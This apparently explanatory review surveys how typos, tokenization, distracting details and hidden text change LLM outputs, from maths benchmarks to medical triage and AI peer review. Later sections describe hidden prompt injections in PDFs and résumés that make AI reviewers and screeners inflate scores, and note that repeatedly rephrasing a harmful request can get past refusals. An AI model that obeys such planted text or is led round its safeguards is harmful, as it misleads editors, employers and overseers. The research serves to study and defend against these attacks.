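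Token boundaries can still greatly affect a model's answers. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3 30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than with two "A"s. They found that the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letter next to it, so that one token held both noise and part of the word. When they forced every character into its own token, the odd result disappeared. The text hadn't changed, so the token boundaries must have caused it.

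A model can also sometimes do better with a split other than its normal one. Llama 3.1 8B's tokeniser groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as commas do, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### How a model rebuilds a broken word

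Models can cope with broken words partly because they put them back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the vectors for the characters with the model's vectors for whole tokens and checked whether the original token was among the five best matches. At the best layer, they recovered 51% to 97% of the original tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

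To test whether the model uses the rebuilt words, the team removed the part of each vector that matched the rebuilt word, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started in the late ones. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy. This is good evidence that the models rebuild words early and depend on the rebuilt words.

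*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces some of this work to the first layer. Copying the output of that layer's attention from one run of a model into another moved the later vectors towards those of the first run. The copy closed 50.8% of the gap between the runs for artificially split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs of words.

A model can rebuild words from distorted text and still score poorly. Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36 points on single-character text, while Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 2 to 9, even though Yang and colleagues recovered a larger share of words from the Llama model. A plausible reason is that the Llama model had rebuilt only about a quarter of the words in its early layers, and the rest may have come too late to be useful.

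Training also affects how a model responds to such changes. Zheng and colleagues found that base models responded to single-character prompts with misspelled nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear", though the replies sometimes showed that the model had understood the question. Zheng and colleagues think that base models treat the odd tokens as misspellings and imitate them, because a continuation normally matches the style of the preceding text. Instruction tuning largely removed the problem.

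### Does the disturbance fade or reach the answer?

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured how far damaged text moves a model's vectors at each layer. They averaged the vectors over the whole text, once for the clean version and once for the damaged one, and calculated:

divergence = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

A value of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction. The team tested five models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters with typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, wrong capitalization, speech-like spellings and homophones, such as "their" for "there".

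In Phi-3.5, 34% to 60% of the initial divergence disappeared by the final layer, and in Gemma 2 9B, 21% to 51% did. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, almost none of it disappeared, and the divergence tended to grow with depth. Homophones were the exception, with more than a third of their divergence disappearing even in these three models.

Models in which the disturbance grows more do not tend to make more mistakes. With three further kinds of character error, Llama 3's final divergence was about five times Phi-3.5's, but Llama 3 still solved 87% to 90% of the maths problems it had solved in clean form, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5. Late growth of the disturbance was also stronger in larger Qwen 2.5 models, although larger models usually cope better with typos. Some of the divergence probably reflects harmless information, such as that the text contains errors.

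Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that as OLMo 2 7B was trained, retokenisation and typos both moved its vectors less and less, except at the final layer, where the average shift grew. That layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth there may be a change of scale rather than a new disturbance. The remaining shift can also help. Given programming problems with the text split into tokens in several different ways, the model solved some that it had never solved with the normal split.

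### Six kinds of change in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) compared how six kinds of change to a text affected four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen 2.5 models. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages, had each model continue them, and measured how much each continuation differed from the one for the original passage. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 on a scale from 0 (an identical continuation) to 1 (a completely different one).

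| Change | 5% altered | 30% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Tokens reordered within a stretch of text | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The percentages in the first two rows refer to characters, which makes the results look worse than they are. If each character has a 5% chance of an error, about 23% of five-letter words will contain at least one error. Typos in a quarter of the words may therefore do about as much harm as replacing a quarter of the words. This is still striking, because a person could easily read the misspelled version.

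Inside GPT-2, random characters and typos also left the vectors least similar to those for clean text, while reordering left them relatively similar. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured difference comes from misalignment. A typo often adds tokens, so the fortieth token of the damaged text may no longer correspond to the fortieth token of the clean text. The table also shows sensitivity rather than lost accuracy, because a different continuation of an encyclopedia passage isn't a mistake.

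One experiment helps distinguish the effects of accidental and deliberate changes. An algorithm chose replacement tokens that made the text as hard as possible for the model to predict, and a control put random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens had a larger effect in all six models. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, for example, the smallest GPT-2's prediction error (its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) rose from 3.9 on clean text to 8.5 with random tokens and 11.0 with chosen ones. Both versions changed the same positions, so the difference came from which tokens the algorithm picked.

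### The ICML 2026 study: how much noise can a model take?

The study by Zhuo and colleagues, which is in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested much heavier noise on GSM8K. The instruction stayed clean, and the problems received one of three treatments:

- **Typos:** each selected word lost a letter, had another replaced, had two swapped and gained a random one. "World" might become "w0adl".
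- **Shuffled letters:** all the letters of each selected word went into random order.
- **Invisible characters:** one, two or three invisible characters followed every visible one, including digits and spaces.

The typos and shuffling affected between 30% and 100% of the words of three or more letters and did not change digits. The models were the chat and reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, and Qwen3 in sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. This table gives the percentage of problems that six of these models solved, with the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode off.

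| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, all words | 1 invisible character | 3 invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek, chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |
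| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

The DeepSeek reasoning model solved 90% of problems in which every longer word was an anagram, though most people would struggle to read them. But when each visible character was followed by three invisible ones, which a person wouldn't notice, four of the six models solved a fifth of the problems or fewer.

Typos did the most damage because they remove information. A shuffled word still has all its letters, and the rest of the sentence narrows down what it could be, but a word with a missing letter and two wrong ones may be impossible to identify. The shuffling also left digits unchanged, and a school maths problem is often easy to guess from its numbers and a few recognisable words. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so some models may have seen the original problems in training. Zhuo and colleagues didn't test for this, and scores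 on newly written problems might be lower.

A model can correct distorted text in two ways. In explicit correction, it writes out a clean version of the problem in its reply before solving it. With one invisible character per visible one, Qwen3 30B wrote out a correct version in 22% of its replies and got 93% of those problems right. It wrote out a faulty version in 45% of replies and got 28% of those right, and it skipped the step in 33% of replies and got 33% of those right.

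Those figures don't prove that rewriting helps, since a problem that is easy to clean up may also be easy to solve. A better test is to tell the model to rewrite the problem. When Qwen3 30B was told to remove the invisible characters first, its accuracy rose from 43% to 66%, and with a worked example it reached 79%. For shuffled words, an instruction to rewrite raised accuracy by a few points when 30% or 50% of the words were affected, but lowered it by six points when all of them were. The instruction didn't reliably help with typos.

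The implicit kind happens inside the model before it writes anything. Zhuo and colleagues infer it from the rewritten text, in which the model produced "the" as a single token even when the worked example spelled it out letter by letter. The model had apparently already identified the word. Experiments by Yang and colleagues support this, though they used correctly spelled words. In Qwen3 14B, Zhuo and colleagues also saw that some parts of the attention step concentrated on the visible characters. To explain shuffled letters, they suggest that the way models encode position makes nearby letters look like a group whose order matters little, but they ran no experiment to test this.

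### When are models robust, and when are they fragile?

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) report much worse results in *Fragile Reasoning*. They took 677 GSM8K problems and either changed people's names or rewrote the numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Qwen 2.5 7B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% of the problems, Llama 3 8B on 33.5% and Mistral 7B on 45.1%.

These rates are suspiciously high. Mistral's rate for number formats alone was 63.1%, and a model can only go from right to wrong on problems it first got right. Labiosa and colleagues measured 59.6% accuracy on clean GSM8K problems for a slightly later version of the same model. Unless the earlier version did far better on the originals, it must have failed nearly every problem with a reformatted number. Something besides the format probably contributed, such as errors in rewriting the problems or extracting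 the answers.

In Mistral, Han and colleagues found that the gap between the model's internal vectors in the original and altered runs was 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. Some of that growth is inevitable, since a different answer needs a different final vector, but the gap in the early layers isn't. Restoring the original vectors at a single layer reversed 43 of 60 flips in Llama 3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that the failures are localized in Llama and spread out in the other two models. However, Labiosa and colleagues found that the technique is unreliable on those two models, where restoring the original vectors at every layer corrected only about two thirds of failures.

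Large instruction-tuned models tolerate noise best, as long as enough of the text remains for them to work out the rest. Small models are more fragile, and every model in the ICML study failed when the noise destroyed most of the letters. Individual answers are also more fragile than average scores. A model can keep 93% of its score on retokenised text while many of its answers flip, so a stable average doesn't guarantee that a particular answer will survive a harmless edit.

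Glitch tokens, an extreme case of fragility, make a model behave strangely even when the rest of the prompt is normal. When researchers asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "Distribute". When asked about "TheNitrome", it described a curry, but when a space was added after "The", it correctly described a game studio. The usual explanation is that such a string was common enough to get its own token but rare in the text used to train the model, so the model never learned a useful vector for it. Ordinary typos very rarely produce glitch tokens.

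### When the model reads the text correctly and is still misled

A correctly spelled sentence can also change an answer, which broken tokens can't explain. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort refund requests, and a customer writes that a manager has already approved the refund. An employee could ask the manager. Unless the shop has connected the model to its records, the model has only the message, so its answer depends on how much weight it gives a claim it can't check.

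A model that handles refund requests has to give weight to customers' claims, because nearly every request consists of them, such as that the parcel came late, the zip broke or the colour was wrong. Most statements in training text are probably sincere, or at least relevant to what follows, so training encourages a model to use them. This also makes it possible to mislead the model with a false claim.

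Data that reads like an instruction causes a separate problem. If the customer writes "mark this request as urgent", the model has to treat the sentence as part of the message and not as an instruction from the shop. Email software stores the sender's address separately from the body, so nothing in the body can change it. An LLM has no such separation, because attention can draw on the whole sequence of tokens. Developers train models to respect the markers between instructions and data, but this training produces only a tendency, so a model can still follow an instruction in the data.

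The markers do have an effect. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction tuning protected models against odd tokens largely because it presented the request and the reply as separate turns. Without that separation, the apparent misspellings in the prompt spread into the reply. This is much milder than a planted instruction, but it shows that text in the data can shape the output when the model hasn't learned a clear boundary.

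The evidence for this second half of the account is less direct. For the first half, researchers have measured how typos change tokens and vectors, and have shown by intervention that models use the words they rebuild. It is also established that LLMs process their input as a single sequence of tokens, and experiments on program comments and planted log entries have measured how often misleading text changes a verdict. But the explanation connecting these two findings, that a model goes wrong because it gives the misleading text too much weight, is an inference from the model's answers.

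The single sequence also explains only some of these errors. A model that could always identify which words came from the customer could still accept a false claim about the manager, as a person could. Clear boundaries should therefore help more against planted instructions than against false claims, which the model needs some way to check. Being better at reading distorted text doesn't protect a model against either, and may make it more vulnerable, because a model that can recover words from invisible or scrambled characters can also recover an instruction that its user never saw.

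## Do irrelevant details and careless writing lead to wrong or dangerous advice?

People usually include details their question doesn't need. A patient asking about a rash may also mention her holiday, and a customer disputing a bill may describe the whole phone call. Unlike typos, these distractors leave every word intact, so the difficulty is in identifying which words matter. Researchers first measured this with school maths problems, which have undisputed answers.

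### Maths problems with one sentence too many

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added an irrelevant sentence to 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K. This is one of them, slightly reworded:

| Version | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now? | 24 |
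| With a distractor | Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years. Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. How old is Jessica now? | 24 |

Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24, and the father's age doesn't matter. (The extra sentence also makes him a father at 14, which might give a careful reader pause.)

Shi and colleagues built such sentences from templates and tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems that a model solved in their original form, it solved at most 18% in all the versions with an added sentence. Because one wrong answer on any version counts as a failure, this figure doesn't show how often a single distractor causes an error. The results depended on how much the added sentence's wording overlapped with the problem's, but little on the size of the number it contained. Telling the model that it could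 ignore irrelevant information helped, as did showing it a worked example that contained some.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions with added clauses that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. These "no-op" clauses, named after a programming instruction that does nothing, lowered scores by up to 65%. Giving the models worked examples with similar clauses didn't solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

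The way models are trained could also explain the result. Textbook problems usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number. Shi and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which irrelevant information also lowered the accuracy of children and some adults. If training is the cause, adding problems with distractors to the training data should help. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, using artificial problems in which they controlled exactly where the distractors went. The distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training with strong distractors improved the results, including on problems unlike those in the training set, so at least part of the weakness comes from the training data.

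### Do newer models still fail?

Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, lose less accuracy than older models but still lose some. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on maths problems in Bangla. Among ordinary models, Qwen 2.5 3B had the largest drop, falling 40.7 points from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary ones. The most harmful distractors gave quantities belonging to someone or something other than the subject of the question, as the sentence about Claire's father does. The tests used small models and a language with relatively little training text, so larger models working in English may lose less.

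In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) test reasoning models with CatAttack, which adds irrelevant text to math problems. One problem asks for the probability of at least ten heads in 12 coin flips if the first two are heads. The answer is 7/128, but DeepSeek V3 answered 7/32 when the problem ended with a remark about how much cats sleep.

To find such additions, Rajeev and colleagues took 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved. GPT-4o wrote an addition to each problem and revised it up to 20 times based on V3's answers. V3 got 574 of the altered problems wrong, and DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also got 114 of those wrong. When people checked the alterations, only 60% had kept the original meaning, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. If the check covered all 114 problems, about 55 were real failures.

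The team then chose three sentences that could follow any maths problem: the cat remark, some advice about saving money, and a question that suggests a wrong answer. They tested these on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The paper describes this as an increase of more than 300%, but a tripling is an increase of 200%.

Even the tripling may be misleading, because the 4.5% is the share of problems that R1 got wrong with at least one of the three sentences. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error each time it answers, three attempts at the clean problem would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time.

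The suggestive question doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving multiplied it by 1.7. The cat remark left it unchanged, despite the abstract's claim that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only three or four wrong answers, so small differences between the sentences could be due to chance.

The additions also often made answers longer. With them, 16% of R1's answers, 10% of o1's and 6% of o3-mini's were at least twice as long. Some of that increase is probably ordinary variation between runs, but longer answers cost more even when they are right.

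Distractors that seem relevant do more harm. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring, a detail that points towards the wrong economic mechanism. With the red herring, accuracy and the share of answers with correct reasoning both fell sharply, by similar amounts. But the final answer still followed from the working in 84.6% of responses, compared with 85.9% without the red herring.

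A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last would therefore miss most of these errors. Asking again might not expose them either, since the models gave the same answer across five rounds about as often with the red herring as without it. Repetition looked more promising in 2023, when Shi and colleagues found that at least one of 20 attempts was right for up to 99.7% of their problems. However, someone who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which attempt is right.

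### Typos and missing words in health questions

Advice about symptoms is much harder to check than the answer to a maths problem, and people often write about symptoms while they are ill or worried. Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, cite research suggesting that about 14% of health searches contain typos.

Their own study added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("heel" for "heal"), or deleted words. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older language model trained on medical text. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of a tweet, assign a medical abstract to a disease category and, for GPT and Llama only, answer a question about a medical note. None of these tasks involves advising a patient, and the study doesn't compare groups of patients.

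Joshi and colleagues report that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 comparisons (56%), and conclude that models are fairly robust. However, they scored each test with three or four measures and counted each score as a separate comparison. With one measure per test, there are 72 comparisons. Performance improved in 5, fell by less than 5% in 35, by 5% to 50% in 28, and by more than half in 4.

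All four of the worst results came from deleting words, while typos and sound-alike words never halved a score. At the highest setting, the researchers deleted half the text, which can easily remove information the model needs. Those cases don't qualify as perturbations, because the text may no longer contain the right answer.

One of the improvements is also doubtful. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", and the model called it a tumour. When the researchers damaged the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the digestive label and was marked correct. But gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so both of the model's answers were true.

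### Should the patient stay at home?

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, came closer to testing advice. They used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They rewrote every message in nine ways. They used Llama 3 8B to swap or remove gender cues and to make the tone more uncertain or more colourful, and simple programs to make the other changes, such as adding typos to 3% of the characters.

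GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med then replied as if they were the doctor. Llama 3 8B extracted from each reply whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

The researchers also reran the unaltered messages, which many studies of this kind don't do. The table shows the results for the question about home care, in percentage points above the change from rerunning alone.

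| Rewrite | Advice changed, either way | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to "manage at home" against doctors' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
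| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had a doctor's answer, so its values are sometimes higher than those in the column before it.

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. That figure is the rate of all changes in advice, including changes from staying at home to coming in. Switches towards home care rose by about 4.6 points on average, and the rise for typos was too small to distinguish from zero.

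After most rewrites, the models changed their advice about visiting a clinic more often for women than for men, and more often advised women against a visit that doctors thought necessary. When the rewrite added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender cues and sorted patients by the gender that each model guessed.

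The study provides less evidence about the other groups it was meant to cover. The researchers used typos to represent people with limited English or little experience of technology, and an uncertain tone to represent people with health anxiety, but they didn't compare messages from real members of those groups.

In the web version of the paper, the patient in the original case is female, but the case without gender cues lists her as "male", and the case with extra spaces has the word "male" in the middle of her sentences. These may be typesetting errors, but if they are in the data, some of the effect of "extra spaces" and "gender removed" comes from a false statement about the patient.

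In a second experiment, the four models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, using either a written summary or a simulated conversation. Seven of the rewrites lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every format. Such similar losses are odd for changes as different as capital letters and a swapped gender. As with GPT-5's nearly uniform losses in Brittlebench, the cause could be some other difference between the clean and altered runs.

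### Too little care or too much?

A later study by some of the same researchers found the opposite problem. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B, MedGemma 27B and a 32B version of DeepSeek R1 with ten doctors with an average of 12 years' experience. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and changes to tone or gender cues often made this worse.

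Both findings can be true. The 2025 study measured switches towards less care, and a model may make more of those when a message is messy while still recommending too much care overall. The study also found that the rewrites didn't change the models' overall accuracy on the three questions, which suggests that the models made fewer errors of the opposite kind. The two studies also used different models and different programs to rewrite the messages.

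The 2026 results also vary by model. In some conditions, Qwen recommended less unnecessary care than most of the other models but missed more patients who needed care, while DeepSeek often made both kinds of error. The evidence supports the claim that careless or emotional writing makes a model's medical advice less predictable, but not the general claim that such writing leads models to send patients away.

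The direction of the error matters because an unnecessary appointment wastes time and money and may lead to tests the patient doesn't need, while missing a necessary one can delay treatment for a serious illness.

### Can tone carry medical information?

All these studies assume that the altered details are irrelevant, and a doctor might disagree. In one of the 2025 rewrites, a patient who originally said she had developed a rash says instead that she thinks she has but isn't sure. That is a different situation, and a good doctor might ask to see the rash. Swearing may be a habit of speech or a sign of severe pain. Gender can also matter, since some diseases, such as lupus, are much more common in women.

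The researchers dealt with this partly by excluding conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer and keeping the lists of medicines and earlier diagnoses intact. These steps remove the clearest cases in which gender matters, but not those in which it only makes one diagnosis more likely than another.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) also tested whether the altered messages change people's decisions. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, 36 medical students answered the same three questions for 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of one case. Their decisions were more stable than those of four models when gender cues or tone changed. But the students often disagreed with each other even about the original texts, so it is hard to treat any one answer as correct.

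*Sense and Sensitivity* reports a stronger test. The correct answer to each question was the majority vote of three doctors who read the original message. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. Rewriting the messages in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen's by 15.9. The new tone might have given the models a good medical reason to change their answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite.

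Averaged over all four rewrites, Qwen still lost 13.0 points of accuracy on these cases. GPT-4o and Llama lost about 3.5 points each, and MedGemma lost 1.3, though its initial accuracy was the lowest. The doctors' accuracy changed by less than one point, but this isn't evidence that doctors are steady, because the researchers had chosen cases in which they were. The result is useful because it shows that the models changed their answers where doctors saw no reason to.

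This answers much, but not all, of the objection. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A doctor might want to see both patients, but one much sooner.

People are also sometimes less consistent than models. In the MedPerturb study, GPT-4 turned some cases into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarised them. The students recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often with the summaries than with the original cases, while the models' overall recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. So a hospital that uses a model to tidy up patients' messages may affect its doctors' decisions, even if the doctors would have handled the original messages well.

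### What written cases can't show about harm

One of the Reddit posts comes from a 21-year-old woman who describes a first seizure. She mentions an earring, her boyfriend, her parents' doubts and a nurse practitioner who told her she had only fainted. The study's yes-or-no questions measure whether advice is wrong but not how much harm it could do, so if a model wrongly advised her to stay at home, that would count as one error, the same as for a patient with a mild rash.

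A written case also omits the follow-up that happens in real care. A doctor who finds a message confusing can phone the patient, and a patient who gets poor advice may ignore it, ask a relative, or come in when the symptoms get worse. A nurse who reviews the model's suggestions will catch some errors, but one who trusts the model may approve advice she would have questioned from a colleague. None of these studies followed real patients or observed staff using a model, so we can't tell from them how many people a change in advice would injure.

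The correct answers are also limited because they are doctors' judgements based on the text, not records of what turned out to be wrong with the patient. Models wrote the uncertain and colourful messages, which may exaggerate how anxious or upset people write. One of the 2025 instructions called for exclamations such as "wow" and "woah", which few people would use when reporting side effects to a cancer clinic.

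### Do typos make models less safe?

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as for instructions on hurting someone. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, tested whether ordinary errors and rewordings change this behaviour. They altered harmful requests without changing their meaning and sent them to several open-weight models.

The answers changed in both directions. In the abstract's example, a model answered the original request but refused the altered one, so the change made that model safer. The abstract reports increased instability but gives no rates, so it doesn't establish that typos make models more dangerous on balance. That would require counting the changes in each direction and comparing them with how answers change when a model gets the same request twice.

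A single harmful request with a typo may be no more likely to get help than one spelled correctly. But if small changes in wording often change the model's response, that is still a weakness, because a determined person can rephrase the request many times and needs only one version to work.

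## Can text hidden from people change a classification or a score?

Some files contain text that reaches the model but never appears on the page, so a person checking the model's output can't see all of its input. In controlled tests, such text has often changed a model's classification or score. We know much less about its effect on real decisions, because people usually find hidden text in files without any record of the model's output.

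### One file, two versions

A PDF file contains characters and instructions for drawing them. A PDF viewer follows the instructions to display a page, but many programs that prepare PDFs for a language model copy out only the characters. The extracted text normally matches the visible page, but it can also include sentences that people can't see, such as white text on a white page. Web pages and emails can also contain hidden text. A browser doesn't display comments in a page's markup or text styled to be invisible, but a program that reads the underlying file may pick up both.

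| How someone hides the text | What a person sees | What a program may extract |
|---|---|---|
| White or tiny type | Blank space, or a speck | Readable sentences |
| Text off the edge of the page or behind a picture | Nothing | Readable sentences |
| Comments or invisible styles in a web page or email | Nothing | Readable sentences |
| Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen | An ordinary word | The same word with extra characters inside it |
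| Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a" | An ordinary word | A different string of characters |
| An altered font | One sentence | Another sentence |

The last method works because a font determines which shape is drawn for each character. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used fonts to insert an instruction into each scientific paper in a test of AI reviewers.

A checker has to look at the text extracted from the file, because hidden text can't be seen on the page. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research, did this with a preprint, according to Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026). He searched the PDF for the word "ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph, that asked for a good review. The search worked only because he had guessed a word in the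 note.

Hidden text can also have innocent causes. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports decorative lettering in the background colour and scraps of watermark that conversion software had left behind. Scanned documents often include an invisible text layer that makes them searchable.

### Damaged words and added sentences

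Zero-width and look-alike characters usually damage words that the reader can see, much as typos do. White or tiny type usually adds new sentences.

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Nicholas Boucher and colleagues altered text with invisible characters, look-alike characters, and control characters that reorder or delete letters on the screen. The altered text looked the same as the original, so the correct label clearly hadn't changed. This is harder to guarantee when an attacker swaps words.

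Boucher and colleagues tested translation systems and several kinds of classifier, including one that detects toxic comments. A single change made the vulnerable systems much worse, and three changes broke most of them. The attacks also worked on commercial products from Microsoft and Google. As with PromptRobust, an algorithm searched for the most damaging changes, so these results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a stray character. Larger models now tolerate some invisible noise, as Zhuo and colleagues showed in their maths tests.

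Hidden sentences can contain instructions, such as a request for a high score, or false claims, such as a skill that a job applicant doesn't have. A false claim may change the score even when the model ignores hidden instructions, because résumés normally list skills.

### Hidden notes to AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot, often against the rules, and some authors have hidden notes in their papers in case this happens.

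Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini on papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences. All the papers dated from before November 2022, so chatbots are unlikely to have written them. The version in the journal *Scientometrics* covers 100 papers and varies the type and position of the hidden text, with repeated runs. The preprint, which describes 5,600 tests, reports that ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. The position of the text also made a difference.

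Assodigitale's *Università di Torino*, an Italian news report, gives a success rate of up to 99% for the same research. "Up to" suggests that 99% was the best result under any one condition, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower figures.

A high rate of obedience doesn't tell us how many verdicts changed, because the model might have given the same verdict without the hidden text. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added a hidden note, of a kind that had circulated online, to two papers that ICLR had rejected. The note asked for a positive review without any negatives. In five repeated runs, GPT-4o ignored the request to leave out negatives. It gave the papers positive reviews with very high ratings, but it also did so without the note. Someone who had tested only the altered papers would have credited the hidden text with those ratings.

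In a study of simulated medical peer reviews in *JAMA Network Open*, clean manuscripts got no recommendations to accept. With hidden instructions, the acceptance rate rose to between 99.2% and 100%, according to Journal Metrics (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports slightly more cautiously that acceptance became nearly universal in some conditions. The hidden text also raised the quality scores from all three AI systems tested and made them worse at finding scientific flaws. The missed flaws are the more worrying result, because a human editor may overrule the review's verdict but won't have a list of the problems it missed.

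*Defenses against LLM prompt injections in academic peer review* also reports a significant effect in tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama on 26 biology preprints. So hidden notes can work on several AI systems, though *Publish to Perish* shows that a particular note may have no effect.

It's less clear whether a reviewer can avoid the problem by asking the chatbot to be strict. Zhicheng Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found that hidden notes made no difference when he explicitly asked for negative or critical comments. In the *JAMA Network Open* study, stricter instructions didn't consistently prevent the effect. That study deserves more weight, since Lin describes only his own informal test. Also, a chatbot told to find fault, as Lin's was, will do so whatever the file contains, even if the paper is good.

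Tests on well-known cases can make chatbots look more resistant to hidden text than they are. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes an informal test on a real preprint with a hidden note. Perplexity, an AI search engine, repeated the note's praise word for word. ChatGPT recognised the preprint as one already exposed for hidden prompts and called the note a serious breach of integrity. When the testers slightly reworded the note, ChatGPT's response to the paper became far more enthusiastic.

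Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports the effect of rewording only a paper's abstract, without changing the science or knowing which model would review the paper. The most effective rewriting raised the acceptance rating by 1.31 points out of 10 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 for GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI review of the original paper had recommended rejection.

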